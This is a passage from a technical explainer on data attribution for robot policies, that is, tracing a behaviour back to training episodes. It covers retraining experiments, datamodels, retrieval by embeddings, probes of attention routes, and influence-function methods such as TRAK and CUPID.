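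Many such changes are harmless, because a gripper that approaches the rim from a slightly different angle may still close on it, but others make the robot drag the object instead of lifting it. The engineer therefore can't work out from the changed actions how much the dragging rate has changed, and has to run the rollouts to measure it.

### Two runs on the same data also differ

The sample-size formula treats each policy as fixed, but training is partly random. If policies trained on identical data have true success rates that vary with standard deviation σ, and the engineer trains R policies with the suspect episodes and R without, running each one n times, she needs

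R ≈ 15.7 × (σ² + p(1−p)/n) / d²

More rollouts shrink the second term in the brackets but not σ². If σ were 3 points, detecting a 1-point effect would take about 141 training runs on each side, however many rollouts she made. For OpenVLA, testing a single suspect episode this way would take 6 million GPU-hours. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about two runs on each side if she made plenty of rollouts.

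Few robotics papers allow an estimate of σ, because few developers train the same large policy several times. The Toyota team states that its uncertainty estimates leave out randomness from training. One of its fine-tuned policies never left its initial pose in 89 of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down. Nobody can tell from that one policy whether the data caused the freezing or whether a policy from another training run on the same data would have moved normally.

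*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for selecting robot training data, gives some evidence of how much success rates vary between training runs. The team trained each policy for LIBERO, a set of simulated household manipulation tasks, with five random seeds and tested each resulting policy in 50 rollouts. On a task involving soup and sauce, the policies trained on all the data succeeded in 20.0 percent of rollouts, with a spread of 15.6 points between seeds. If that spread is a standard deviation, chance in the rollouts would account for only about 5.7 points, and most of the rest would come from training. On a task with a book, the spread for policies trained on the selected data was 1.7 points, less than chance alone should produce, so five seeds are too few to measure the spread well.

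Changes in the training set-up can also alter a policy's behaviour. InstructVLA's developers repeated their pretraining on eight processors instead of 64, with half as many passes through the data. Success on one simulated task with an apple fell from 50.3 to 31.7 percent, while success on a drawer task rose from 52.3 to 61.8 percent. An outsider who retrained the policy on cheaper equipment, without certain episodes, might wrongly attribute changes of this size to the missing data.

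### Ten copies of one episode

The effect of redundant episodes is harder to detect when there are more copies. Suppose a robot drags the bin in 90 percent of trials if its training set includes at least one of ten nearly identical episodes, and in 10 percent if it includes none. An engineer who removes up to nine of them and retrains will see no effect, even with unlimited computing power. She will see the 80-point drop only if she removes all ten.

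The engineer can't test every combination of episodes because there are too many. Ten episodes form 1,023 possible groups, and the 300 bin episodes form about 2 × 10^90. It would be quicker to remove half of the dataset, retrain, check whether the behaviour disappears, and keep halving the part responsible. For 970,000 episodes this takes about 20 runs, or 430,000 GPU-hours if each run uses as much compute as training OpenVLA. But if each half contains some of the ten copies, the behaviour remains whichever half she removes, and the search stops at the first step. She therefore needs to find the copies before she can test them together.

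Episodes from different sources can also depend on each other. An experiment in *Qwen-VLA* (Qwen Team, 2026) shows this. Early in training, the team taught the policy's action module to produce movements from text alone. They varied the data for this stage, kept the later training the same, and measured success on simulated tasks with a WidowX arm.

| Data for the text-to-action stage | Success rate |
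|---|---|
| None (stage skipped) | 60.9% |
| Real robot movements only | 51.0% |
| Synthetic movements only | 64.1% |
| About 80% real, 20% synthetic | 71.1% |

Training on real movements alone lowered success by 9.9 points compared with skipping the stage. But removing them from the mixture also lowered success, by 7.0 points, from 71.1 to 64.1. Removing the synthetic movements lowered it by 20.1 points. Removing both lowered it by 10.2 points, far less than the 27.1-point sum of the two separate drops.

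These figures also depend on the rest of the training. Extending the text-to-action stage from 2,000 to 40,000 steps lowered success from 71.1 to 60.4 percent, slightly below the policy that skipped the stage. The team also chose the mixture because it scored best, which tends to overstate its success rate. The interaction between real and synthetic movements is about 17 points, too large for a few points of noise to explain, but a smaller one might not be real.

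### Removing whole sources

Developers of large policies mostly remove entire sources, because that takes only a few training runs and the effects can be large enough to detect. *π0.5* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) reports such a test. The policy's training data included about 400 hours from mobile robots in about 100 homes, episodes from fixed arms in other homes, laboratory episodes from many robots, and web images with text. The developers trained one version without the web data, one without the fixed-arm episodes, one without the laboratory episodes, and one without the fixed-arm or laboratory episodes. They ran each version ten times on each of four household tasks in mock homes that were not in the training data.

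Removing either the fixed-arm episodes or the laboratory episodes significantly reduced performance, and removing both reduced it further. An investigator who searched only the mobile robot's own episodes would therefore miss some of the data that contributed to its performance. Removing the web data made no significant difference to the four tasks, but it did in a separate test with unfamiliar kinds of object.

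The lack of a significant difference on the household tasks is weak evidence that web data had no effect. If a policy succeeds 80 percent of the time, forty pass-or-fail trials per policy would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 25 percentage points. The developers scored partial progress, which makes smaller changes easier to detect, but they could still have missed a moderate effect. They also removed only the web data they had added to the robot training, so whatever the pretrained backbone had learned from the web remained.

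Even removing whole data sources can take too much compute if the full training has to be repeated each time. Physical Intelligence tested how much the number of homes mattered by comparing policies with mobile-robot data from between 3 and 104 locations. To reduce the compute needed, the developers pretrained without any mobile-robot data and varied only the post-training. Performance generally improved with more locations, and the policy with 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. Both of these policies did much worse when the developers trained them directly on the mobile-robot data, without the other sources. Finding recordings of the room where a robot operated is therefore not enough to explain how well it did there.

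Removing the same kind of data can have a large effect in one test and almost none in another. The Qwen Team trained on data from two simulated robots, separately and together. Success on the first robot was 62.8 percent with separate training and 63.0 to 63.3 percent with joint training, depending on the design. On the second it was 53.4 percent with separate training and 52.1 to 53.2 percent with joint training. Unlike in π0.5, each robot gained almost nothing from the other's data. Adding image-and-text data made little difference on two benchmarks but raised success from 51.1 to 56.0 percent on RoboCasa-GR1, where a humanoid works in cluttered kitchens. When the team skipped all pretraining and trained a real two-armed robot from scratch, average success fell from 83.6 to 48.5 percent on familiar tasks, and from 76.9 to 36.2 percent with unfamiliar colours, objects, positions, backgrounds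 and instructions.

One possible explanation is that data from elsewhere matters most where the robot's own data is scarce. The Toyota team found some support for this when it pretrained policies on all of its data, on its own recordings without the public datasets, and on half or a quarter of the tasks in those recordings. It then fine-tuned each policy on different amounts of data for new tasks. With 15 percent of the new-task data, every reduction in pretraining data measurably reduced performance. The team concludes that less pretraining might be enough when there is plenty of new-task data. The effect of a pretraining source on a behaviour can therefore change when a customer adds demonstrations, even though the pretraining episodes stay the same.

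### Predicting the result from random subsets

Datamodels make better use of each training run. Instead of removing one episode at a time, the researcher draws many random subsets of the data, trains a policy on each and measures the result. She then fits a simple formula that predicts the result from the list of episodes in the subset:

predicted result = sum of τ(z) over all episodes z in the subset

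The score τ(z) estimates how much episode z adds. This method needs fewer runs than testing each episode separately, because every run helps estimate the effect of every episode. With 10,000 subsets that each contain a tenth of the data, a given episode is in about 1,000 subsets and missing from about 9,000. If results have a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, comparing the average result with and without the episode gives its effect with a standard error of about a third of a point.

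Dass and colleagues used these numbers in MetaWorld, a simulation with 50 manipulation tasks. Their policies were small networks that received the positions of objects instead of images, so training and testing 10,000 of them took eight hours on eight A100s. For a policy like OpenVLA, 10,000 runs, each using a tenth of the compute of full training, would take about 21 million GPU-hours. That is still far too much to be practical, though it is roughly a thousandth of the compute needed to remove each episode in turn and retrain.

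A datamodel also measures something slightly different from a leave-one-out effect, because it averages over small random subsets. In the example of the ten dragging episodes, a subset with a tenth of the data has a 35 percent chance of containing none of them, which makes their effect visible, and the best-fitting score for each is about 31 points. With half of the data, all ten would be missing from only one in 1,024 subsets, and each score would be about 0.16 points. The scores add up to 310 points in the first case and 1.6 in the second, while the true group effect is 80. They can still rank the dragging episodes above irrelevant ones, which is enough for choosing data, but their sum doesn't measure the group's contribution.

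Another problem with robots is that measuring each policy takes rollouts. Dass and colleagues replace them with a proxy, the policy's average error in reproducing the actions in a few held-out demonstrations of the target task. They checked the proxy on four MetaWorld tasks by using it to choose the best tenth of the data, and then choosing a tenth using actual success rates from simulated rollouts instead. Policies trained on the proxy's selection succeeded only slightly less often than those trained on the other. The proxy seems good enough for choosing data in these tasks, but it doesn't capture errors that compound, because the policy never has to deal with the results of its own actions.

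For larger policies, the researchers also had to replace retraining on many subsets with a gradient-based estimate of how the proxy would change if each example counted slightly more. They calculated this estimate through the last 100 steps of training, which takes three to five times as long as ordinary training. For Octo, an open robot policy, and 300,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment, it took three to four days on four A100s. Scores for single moments were too noisy, so the researchers scored 15-step pieces of episodes in LIBERO and whole episodes in Open X-Embodiment.

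The data DataMIL selected gave the best average result in each setting, but some margins are small. In MetaWorld, success was about 10 percent higher than with the best competing method. In LIBERO, DataMIL averaged 37.8 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for training on all the data and 36.4 percent for the best method that selects by similarity. The reported spreads imply a standard error of about 1.7 points for the 1.4-point gap between DataMIL and the similarity method, so the results don't show which of the two is better. DataMIL had the highest score on only two of the ten tasks.

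The real-robot tests used the mixed Open X-Embodiment data, and each method selected 1 percent of it or less. The table gives success rates in percent. Each policy comes from a single training run, and the three-task test counts each partial success as half a success.

| Task | Rollouts per method | Random selection | Best similarity method | DataMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Franka arm | 14 | 35.7 | 57.1 | 50.0 |
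| Pouch, Franka arm | 17 | 17.6 | 41.2 | 70.6 |
| Sink, Tiago robot | 39 | 43.6 | 46.2 | 64.1 |
| Three tasks, Franka arm | 32 | 26.6 | 50.0 | 59.4 |

On the pouch task, the policy trained with DataMIL's selection succeeded in 12 of 17 rollouts, compared with 7 for the best similarity method and 3 for random selection. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between DataMIL and random selection, but it could explain the gap between DataMIL and the similarity method. The Tiago result is the most interesting for tracing because the methods selected from data that included no Tiago robots. DataMIL chose episodes from several other robots working at tables, and those episodes improved the policy.

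These experiments test whether the selected episodes help a new policy, not whether they caused an existing policy's behaviour. The researchers also started from a version of Octo that had already trained on the collections they were selecting from, so episodes outside the selection could still affect the policy through its pretrained weights. To trace the dragging bin with this method, an engineer could replace the target demonstrations with recordings of the dragging and estimate which episodes make those actions more likely. To confirm the answer, she would still have to remove the top-ranked episodes from every stage of training and retrain.

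Dass and colleagues found that the highest- and lowest-ranked examples usually looked alike, often with the same robot or from the same dataset, so looking at the top-ranked episodes would not show whether the ranking is right. They suggest that the actions in some of these similar scenes suit the target task, while those in others mislead the policy.

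## Searching for episodes that resemble the behaviour

Before an engineer can test episodes by removing them, she needs a list of candidates. She can get one with the least computation by searching the training set for recordings that resemble what the robot did. Preparing OpenVLA's 970,000 episodes for searching would take about 81 GPU-hours, assuming that they average 300 frames and that one GPU prepares 1,000 frames a second. Training the policy once takes 21,500 GPU-hours. She prepares the set once and can then search for as many behaviours as she likes. The episodes she finds are only candidates, because a recording can resemble a behaviour without having caused it.

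### How a search works

The engineer first runs every frame of the rollout and of the stored episodes through an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar embeddings. Memmel, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *STRAP*, used DINOv2, a general image network that had learned from unlabelled pictures. They measured the difference between two frames as the straight-line distance between their embeddings:

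C(i, j) = ‖F(oᵢ) − F(pⱼ)‖

Here F is the encoder, oᵢ is frame i of the query (the recording to match) and pⱼ is frame j of a stored episode.

She then has to choose how much of the rollout to compare. An episode may contain the same drag as the rollout but differ everywhere else, so comparing whole episodes could miss it. A single frame shows too little, because an image of a gripper on a rim doesn't show whether the bin is about to slide or rise. Memmel and colleagues compare segments. They cut the query wherever the gripper almost stops, since a short pause often separates two movements, and merge the pieces until each has at least 20 frames.

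They leave the stored episodes uncut. For each piece of the query, a method called dynamic time warping finds the best-fitting stretch of each stored episode, even if one robot moved faster than the other. It fills in a table one cell at a time:

D(i, j) = C(i, j) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

Cell (i, j) of the table holds the smallest total distance for matching the first i frames of the piece to a stretch of the episode that ends at frame j. The best-matching stretch can start at any frame, and it ends where the last row has its smallest value. The engineer sorts these stretches by total distance and keeps the closest K, for example 100. She then watches them beside the rollout and looks up their operators, sites and instructions in the training records.

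### What each kind of feature finds

*Data Retrieval with Importance Weights for Few-Shot Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that most search methods use the same straight-line distance and differ mainly in what they encode. The choice of features therefore largely determines which episodes a search returns.

*Behavior Retrieval* (Du, Nair and colleagues, 2023) encodes each image together with the action recorded at that moment, because a similar scene may show an action from a different task. In one example, a robot holds a square nut near two pegs, and some recordings show it going to the wrong peg. For the dragged bin, these features should favour moments when a similar arm gripped a similar rim and pulled it rather than lifted it.

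Optical flow describes how each point in the image moves between one frame and a later one, and leaves out colour and texture. In *FlowRetrieval*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) use it to match movements across objects that look different, such as turning a doorknob and turning a tap. They argue that text labels are too coarse for this, since "open the door" covers both knobs and handles. A flow search for the bin could find episodes of another robot pushing chairs and crates, but a different camera angle would change the flow even for the same movement.

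Searching by image features finds episodes with similar scenes and objects. When Memmel and colleagues searched this way for a robot putting a black bowl in a bottom drawer and closing it, they retrieved segments from only 5 of 90 tasks, each of which shared a step with the target. The search matched drawers across different surface textures, whether the bowl was on the table or inside the drawer. A search by optical flow missed most of these related tasks.

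An engineer could also compare the policy's internal embeddings. Unlike a comparison of recordings alone, this would give results that depend on the policy.

Researchers built these three methods to select training data for a new task, not to explain what an existing policy did, so they judge a search by whether a policy trained on the matches performs better. Memmel and colleagues ran this comparison on ten long simulated tasks, with five demonstrations of each and 4,500 stored episodes to search.

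| Data added to the five demonstrations | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| Single moments, matched by image and action (Behavior Retrieval) | 33.4% |
| Single moments, matched by optical flow (FlowRetrieval) | 33.1% |
| Single moments, matched by DINOv2 image features | 28.4% |
| Whole episodes, matched by DINOv2 image features | 41.4% |
| Segments, matched by DINOv2 image features, K = 100 | 45.6% |
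| The same, with the best K for each task | 58.1% |

All three searches for single moments did worse on average than no search. On a task with a book, adding the moments that Behavior Retrieval matched cut success from 75.3 to 16.0 percent. Those moments had a large effect on the policy, but in the opposite direction to what their similarity suggested. Searching for segments worked better on average than searching for whole episodes, though not on every task. The last row probably overstates what a search can do, because it uses the number of matches that worked best for each task.

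Optical flow did no better than Behavior Retrieval in the comparison above, but Lin and colleagues report that in their own tests its average success was 27 percent higher than that of the best earlier retrieval method. The best features evidently depend on the task and the stored data, so an engineer tracing an unfamiliar behaviour should try several.

### When a near match is good evidence

A ranking always has a top entry, even if nothing in the dataset resembles the behaviour. Du and colleagues rescale their scores so that the closest stored moment gets 1 and the farthest gets 0, then keep everything above a threshold, typically between 0.6 and 0.8. This works for selecting data, but the closest moment scores 1 however little it resembles the behaviour. The engineer should therefore compare that moment's distance from the behaviour before rescaling with the distance between two ordinary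 demonstrations of the same task.

The query can also decide the answer in advance. If it includes the drag, the search will favour episodes with dragging whatever caused the behaviour. She can avoid this by ending the query just before the gripper pulls, then checking what happened next in the matching episodes. Suppose all twelve of the closest episodes continue with a drag, although only two thirds of the bin episodes do. The probability of this by chance is

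(2/3)^12 ≈ 0.8 percent

if the episodes are independent. If one operator recorded all twelve in an afternoon, they are closer to a single piece of evidence. Even independent matches would show only that dragging and this kind of scene go together in the data. They would not show which feature of the scene the policy responds to, which is the mistake the older method made in the bookshelf experiment.

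A useful control is a second search that starts from a rollout in which the robot lifted the bin. If it returns the same twelve episodes, those episodes can't explain why the robot dragged the bin in one rollout and lifted it in the other.

Watching the matches helps to catch wrong labels and irrelevant scenes, but a person's opinion of an episode is a poor guide to its effect. In *ATHENA*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), policies trained on two thirds of the demonstrations, chosen by expert-defined quality, succeeded in 47.3 percent of real-robot trials, compared with 50.0 percent for a random two thirds and 60.0 percent for the full set. With 150 trials per policy, the gap between the two selections could be chance, but there is no sign that the quality scores helped. An engineer who assumes that the clumsiest-looking match caused the behaviour may therefore be wrong.

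### Policies that replay their demonstrations

A near match would be much stronger evidence if the policy worked by looking up a stored episode and copying it. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that some policies do almost exactly this. A diffusion policy produces a sequence of actions by starting from random numbers and removing the noise step by step, guided by the camera images. Developers typically train one on 50 to 200 demonstrations, although it often has more than 100 million weights.

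The researchers trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, with 30 demonstrations at 30 different positions. They then compared each movement it produced with the closest demonstration, using the score

S = 1 − d(produced, closest) / d(closest, second closest)

where d is the average distance between two paths. A perfect replay scores 1, and a path halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5. If the policy had learned a general rule for reaching towards a cup, placing the cup between training positions should have produced a path in between. Instead, the policy nearly replayed one of the neighbouring demonstrations. With the cup in its training positions, the scores were close to 1. They stayed close to 1 when the researchers added unfamiliar objects, and even when they replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog.

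He and colleagues also built an explicit lookup table, which finds the most similar stored moment and plays back its actions. It matched the diffusion policy's 100 percent success on familiar cup positions, with a model less than a hundredth of the size. A lookup table is therefore enough for this task, but the diffusion policy could be grasping the cup by a different mechanism, so the replay scores are better evidence of how it works.

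Even a policy that replays demonstrations may not replay the one an image search would find. In two of seven tests with altered scenes, the diffusion policy produced an action sequence recorded for a different cup position. With unfamiliar images, it tended to produce the same one or two sequences. An engineer should therefore search by the robot's actions as well as its camera images. A replay also does not establish a leave-one-out effect, because the policy might replay a similar demonstration if developers removed the matched one.

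He and colleagues caution that they tested only small datasets, so these results may not apply to large mixtures. In a simplified experiment, they trained a network with about 9.5 million weights to generate points on the outline of a star. With 20 training points it reproduced those points, but with 100,000 it learned the whole outline. Robot policies also vary widely in how much data they have for their size. A diffusion policy with 100 million weights and 200 half-minute demonstrations has about 17,000 weights for each second of data, while Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has about 29 for each second of its pretraining recordings. This crude comparison suggests that the larger policy has much less room to store each recording separately.

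The score also becomes hard to interpret in a large dataset. Suppose a produced path lies 1 centimetre from the closest demonstration. If the next demonstration is 10 centimetres from the closest one, the score is 0.9. If a larger dataset contains another demonstration 1 centimetre from the closest one, the same path scores 0. The path is still as close to a recording as before, but the engineer can no longer tell which of the two recordings it came from.

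A large policy could still replay demonstrations if developers post-train it on a small set of them. Memmel and colleagues found it hard to decide when to stop fine-tuning, because their policies easily ended up either undertrained or replaying demonstrations exactly. A near match among a few hundred post-training demonstrations is therefore better evidence of replay than an equally near match among a million pretraining episodes.

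### Where the search breaks down

In a large dataset, many episodes may match equally well. If all 200 drags are about equally close to the rollout, their order may depend on lighting or camera position, and a list of 100 would arbitrarily leave out half of them. Synthetic variants make this worse, since 501 copies of one person's drag could fill the list and exclude every other source. The engineer should group matches by original demonstration and report how many lie within a small distance of the closest one.

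A behaviour can also combine several sources. Searching by segment helps when the parts follow one another. A robot that puts a mug in a drawer and closes the drawer might have learned the first half from one task and the second half from another, and Memmel and colleagues designed their method to find both. Searching by segment helps less when the parts occur together. If a robot learned where to grip from one set of episodes and how hard to pull from another, no single segment would look like the whole behaviour.

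Sometimes the cause of a behaviour doesn't look like the behaviour. The episodes with chairs and crates, from which the household robot learned to drag, would rank low in an image search. An image search could never find the synthetic movements in the Qwen Team's text-to-action training, since that stage used no camera images. If a filter had removed most of the lifting episodes before training, the cause would be their absence, and there would be no recording to find.

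The pretrained backbone's training data creates a similar gap. A web photograph of a bin has no recorded action, so Behavior Retrieval can't compare it with the robot's movement, and a still image has no optical flow to compare. If the engineer had the web photographs, an image encoder could rank them by their resemblance to the kitchen, but a close match wouldn't explain why the robot pulled instead of lifting.

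### Inspecting the policy itself

An engineer can also examine how the trained policy computes its actions, instead of searching the data. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did this for π0.5 and OpenVLA. Both policies process images and text as sequences of small pieces, and a mechanism called attention controls which pieces can pass information to which others. The researchers blocked some of these routes and measured how often the policy still succeeded. The table averages their results over four groups of simulated tasks, with 200 rollouts per group.

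| Route blocked | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 70.5% |
| Between images and text, before generating actions | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| From text, while generating actions | 83.1% | 0.0% |
| From images, while generating actions | 1.0% | 23.4% |

π0.5 depended almost entirely on direct access to the images while it generated actions. Blocking only the words of the instruction at that stage cost it just 1.3 points, although those words could still have had an effect earlier, when images and text exchange information. OpenVLA failed completely without its text prompt. Shi and colleagues caution that a blocked route shows what a policy needs under that particular intervention, and that the resulting failures may differ from those a robot has in ordinary use.

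The researchers also changed the inputs. Painting over the target object with background lowered π0.5's success by 76 points on average. OpenVLA's success fell more when they painted over the robot (69 points) than the object (48 points). Hiding parts of the background reduced success for every model they tested, which suggests that the policies partly rely on the layout of the scene. When they changed the object named in an instruction, the policies often continued with the original task.

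Some policies also write out their reasoning before acting, which an engineer can read, but this text is not a reliable account of how the policy chose the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes. Further training often improved the planned path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or didn't fit the scene. The researchers note that a policy can write consistent reasoning and still compute its action without using that reasoning.

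None of these tests identifies a training episode. Shi and colleagues come closest by comparing the pretrained backbone, the general robot policy and the version fine-tuned for particular tasks. Between these stages, π0.5's internal representations changed most for text, while OpenVLA's changed mainly for images and for images and text combined. This comparison can trace a change to a stage, but each stage may contain thousands of episodes or more. Because representations change between stages, an earlier version of the policy may rank the same episodes differently, so an engineer who searches with the policy's own embeddings should take them from the version that ran on the robot.

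Inspection is most useful for deciding what to search for. Suppose the household robot lifts the bin instead of dragging it when the engineer masks the tiled floor in its camera images. She then knows that the floor affects the choice, so she can search for episodes with similar tiles and count how many show dragging. But she can't tell from masking whether the policy learned to associate tiles with dragging from a dozen episodes in one kitchen or from a thousand across many, because the effect would be the same.

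## Estimating the influence of episodes on small policies

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a finished policy's weights, and therefore the robot's behaviour, would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Agia and colleagues report that scoring a whole set of demonstrations this way takes about as much computing as training the policy once.

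### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise L(θ), the average loss over n examples. Suppose an engineer gives one example z a little extra weight ε. Training then minimises

L(θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ)

and the best weights move slightly, to θ_ε. At a minimum the loss has no slope in any direction, so

∇L(θ_ε) + ε ∇ℓ(z; θ_ε) = 0

Here ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to every weight. The equation holds for every small ε, so its left side can't change as ε grows from zero. Differentiating it at ε = 0 gives

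H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z; θ) = 0

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of L. It describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move away from the minimum. Solving for dθ/dε shows how the weights respond to the extra weight on z. Multiplying by ∇f, the gradient of the behaviour, then shows how the behaviour responds:

df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The last factor, together with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on the example would move the weights. Multiplying by the inverse of H shrinks that movement in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving the weights far in those directions would sharply raise the loss on the training data. The first factor, ∇f, measures how much the behaviour depends on each weight. An example can move some weights a lot and still have no influence on dragging, if dragging doesn't depend on those weights.

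Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The estimated leave-one-out effect is therefore

Δ(z) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

An engineer has to check the sign convention before she deletes any examples. If f is a loss, helpful examples have negative influence, because giving them more weight lowers the loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score means removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

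### A policy with one weight

A very small policy might have a single weight θ, which is the action it outputs, such as how high to raise the gripper. The actions in its four demonstrations are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0. If the loss on a demonstration with action a is ½(θ − a)², the average loss is smallest when θ is the mean of the four actions, so the trained policy outputs 0.4.

The behaviour of interest is the action itself, so f = θ and ∇f = 1. The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every demonstration, so H = 1. For the last demonstration, the gradient of the loss is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. The estimated effect of removing it is

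Δ ≈ ¼ × 1 × 1 × (−0.6) = −0.15

which predicts an action of 0.25. Retraining on the other three demonstrations gives 0.2, so the true change is −0.20.

The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the loss with all four demonstrations. Removing one leaves ¾ of that curvature, so the same gradient moves the weight further. Dividing −0.15 by ¾ gives exactly the true effect, −0.20. In this simple policy, the estimate for one demonstration out of n is always (n − 1)/n of the true effect, so with 100 demonstrations it would be 1 percent too small. Removing several demonstrations together makes the error larger.

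| Removed | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 0.2 demonstrations | +0.05 | +0.067 |
| The 1.0 demonstration | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Both of these together | −0.10 | −0.20 |

When the engineer removes half of the data, the estimate is half of the true effect, however many demonstrations there are.

Neural networks depart further from the derivation's assumptions of a smooth loss, weights at an exact minimum and an invertible H. Developers usually stop training before the weights settle, and some combinations of weights may barely affect the loss, leaving H without a usable inverse. Experiments are needed to measure how far the estimates then differ from the results of retraining.

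### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a policy with 10 million weights, that makes 100 trillion entries, or 400 terabytes at four bytes each. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) avoids storing it by combining several approximations.

They first approximate the model's output as a linear function of its weights near their trained values. Each example's gradient then serves as an input to a simple linear model, for which statisticians already had good formulas. To shorten each gradient from 10 million numbers to a few thousand, they multiply it by the same table of random numbers. This random projection discards most of the detail, but a mathematical result from 1984 guarantees that, with high probability, the products between pairs of gradients stay nearly the same, apart from a common scale. The influence formula uses the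 gradients only through these products.

The Gauss-Newton approximation then replaces the second derivatives in H. For each example, the computer multiplies the output's projected gradient by itself to get a square table, then combines the tables from all examples. With 4,000 numbers per gradient, the result has 16 million entries, which fit easily in memory. It never has negative curvature, whereas the full Hessian can if the network has not reached a minimum. In the one-weight policy, the output changes by exactly as much as the weight, so every table contains a single 1 and the approximation is exact.

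The projection has to be large enough for the model and data. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a projection that is too small can make influential examples impossible to tell apart from unrelated ones.

TRAK leaves out the correction that would turn −0.15 into −0.20. The classical formula for logistic regression has a denominator that makes a similar correction, but Park and colleagues found that it made little difference to the scores. TRAK averages its scores over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. This evens out differences between training runs that don't come from the data. As with datamodels, the random subsets also help reveal the effect of duplicates. On image classifiers and language models, TRAK predicted the outputs of retrained models about as well as datamodels did, using less than a hundredth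 of the computation on average.

### From single actions to success

CUPID, the method Agia and colleagues used to analyse the recycling bin and the bookshelf, applies this calculation to a policy's success. It measures success in rollouts because the training loss covers only situations that the demonstrators reached. A policy's own errors take it into other situations, for which nobody recorded a correct action.

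To use the influence formula, the engineer needs the gradient of the expected return J, the average of the return R(τ) over all the rollouts τ that the policy might produce. It seems impossible to calculate, because success depends on friction, collisions and other physics for which she has no formula. A standard identity from reinforcement learning avoids the problem. The probability of a rollout is the probability of its starting situation, multiplied at every step by the probability that the policy picks its action and the probability that the world responds as it did. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on the weights. The others disappear from the gradient, which leaves

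∇J = average over rollouts of [ R(τ) × Σ ∇log π(a′ | s′) ]

where π(a′ | s′) is the probability that the policy gives to action a′ in situation s′, and the sum runs over the moments of the rollout.

Putting this into the influence formula splits the problem into small pieces. The action influence of a recorded moment (s, a) on a moment (s′, a′) of a rollout is

Ψₐ = −∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

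It is positive if giving the recorded moment more weight would make the robot's action more likely. The performance influence of a whole demonstration ξ adds these up and weights them by how each rollout ended:

Ψ(ξ) = average over rollouts of [ (R(τ)/T) × Σ Σ Ψₐ ]

The two sums run over all moments of the rollout and of the demonstration. T is the length of a demonstration, which here is the same for all demonstrations.

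Suppose the household robot fails once by dragging the bin and succeeds once by lifting it (the numbers are again invented). A dragging demonstration has a total action influence, after division by T, of +6 on the failed rollout and −1 on the successful one. Its performance influence is (−6 − 1)/2 = −3.5. For a lifting demonstration with corresponding values of −2 and +4, the performance influence is (2 + 4)/2 = +3. Success should become more likely if the dragging demonstration is removed and less likely if the lifting demonstration is removed.

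An engineer can trace other behaviours by changing the return. If R is 1 when the robot drags the bin and 0 when it doesn't, then J is the dragging rate, and the same formula estimates how each demonstration affects that rate.

The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it m times and mark each rollout +1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. Calculate a projected gradient for every moment in the rollouts and the demonstrations.
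4. Combine them into a performance influence for each demonstration, and rank the demonstrations.
5. Remove the k lowest-ranked ones, or add the k highest-ranked from a new batch.
6. Retrain and test the new policy in fresh rollouts.

Removing a demonstration changes the return by an estimated −Ψ(ξ)/n, and adding one changes it by an estimated +Ψ(ξ)/n. Agia and colleagues estimate the effect of removing or adding a group of demonstrations by summing these individual estimates.

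The researchers tested CUPID on diffusion policies, for which log π is hard to calculate because the action emerges from many denoising steps. They replaced it with the average squared size of the network's noise prediction, for both the rollouts and the demonstrations. The training loss was the more obvious replacement, but the recorded moments it scored highest rarely resembled what the robot was doing. In earlier research on diffusion models, scores based on the squared noise prediction had also matched the effects of removing data better than scores based on the loss. Because of this replacement, the derivation doesn't strictly apply to the scores in the experiments, so the main evidence for them is the results of retraining.

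### How well the ranking works

RoboMimic is a simulation benchmark with demonstrations from several people and a quality label for each. Agia and colleagues used three of its tasks, Lift, Square and Transport, with 300 demonstrations per task. In some tests they removed demonstrations from a random two thirds of the data, and in others they started with a random third and selected demonstrations to add. CUPID could use 100 rollouts to score the demonstrations. They measured each new policy's success over 500 further rollouts, repeated the experiments with three random seeds, and trained about 500 policies in all.

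The results differed sharply between tasks. On Lift, about 15 percent of the dataset was enough for the best performance, so most demonstrations were redundant. On Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Removing the right demonstrations helped on Transport, which needs two arms to work together precisely. A variant called CUPID-Quality gives half the weight to a second score, which penalises demonstrations with extreme action influences. On Transport, a policy trained on the demonstrations it selected beat the published diffusion policy with less than a third of the 300 demonstrations and less than a tenth of the parameters.

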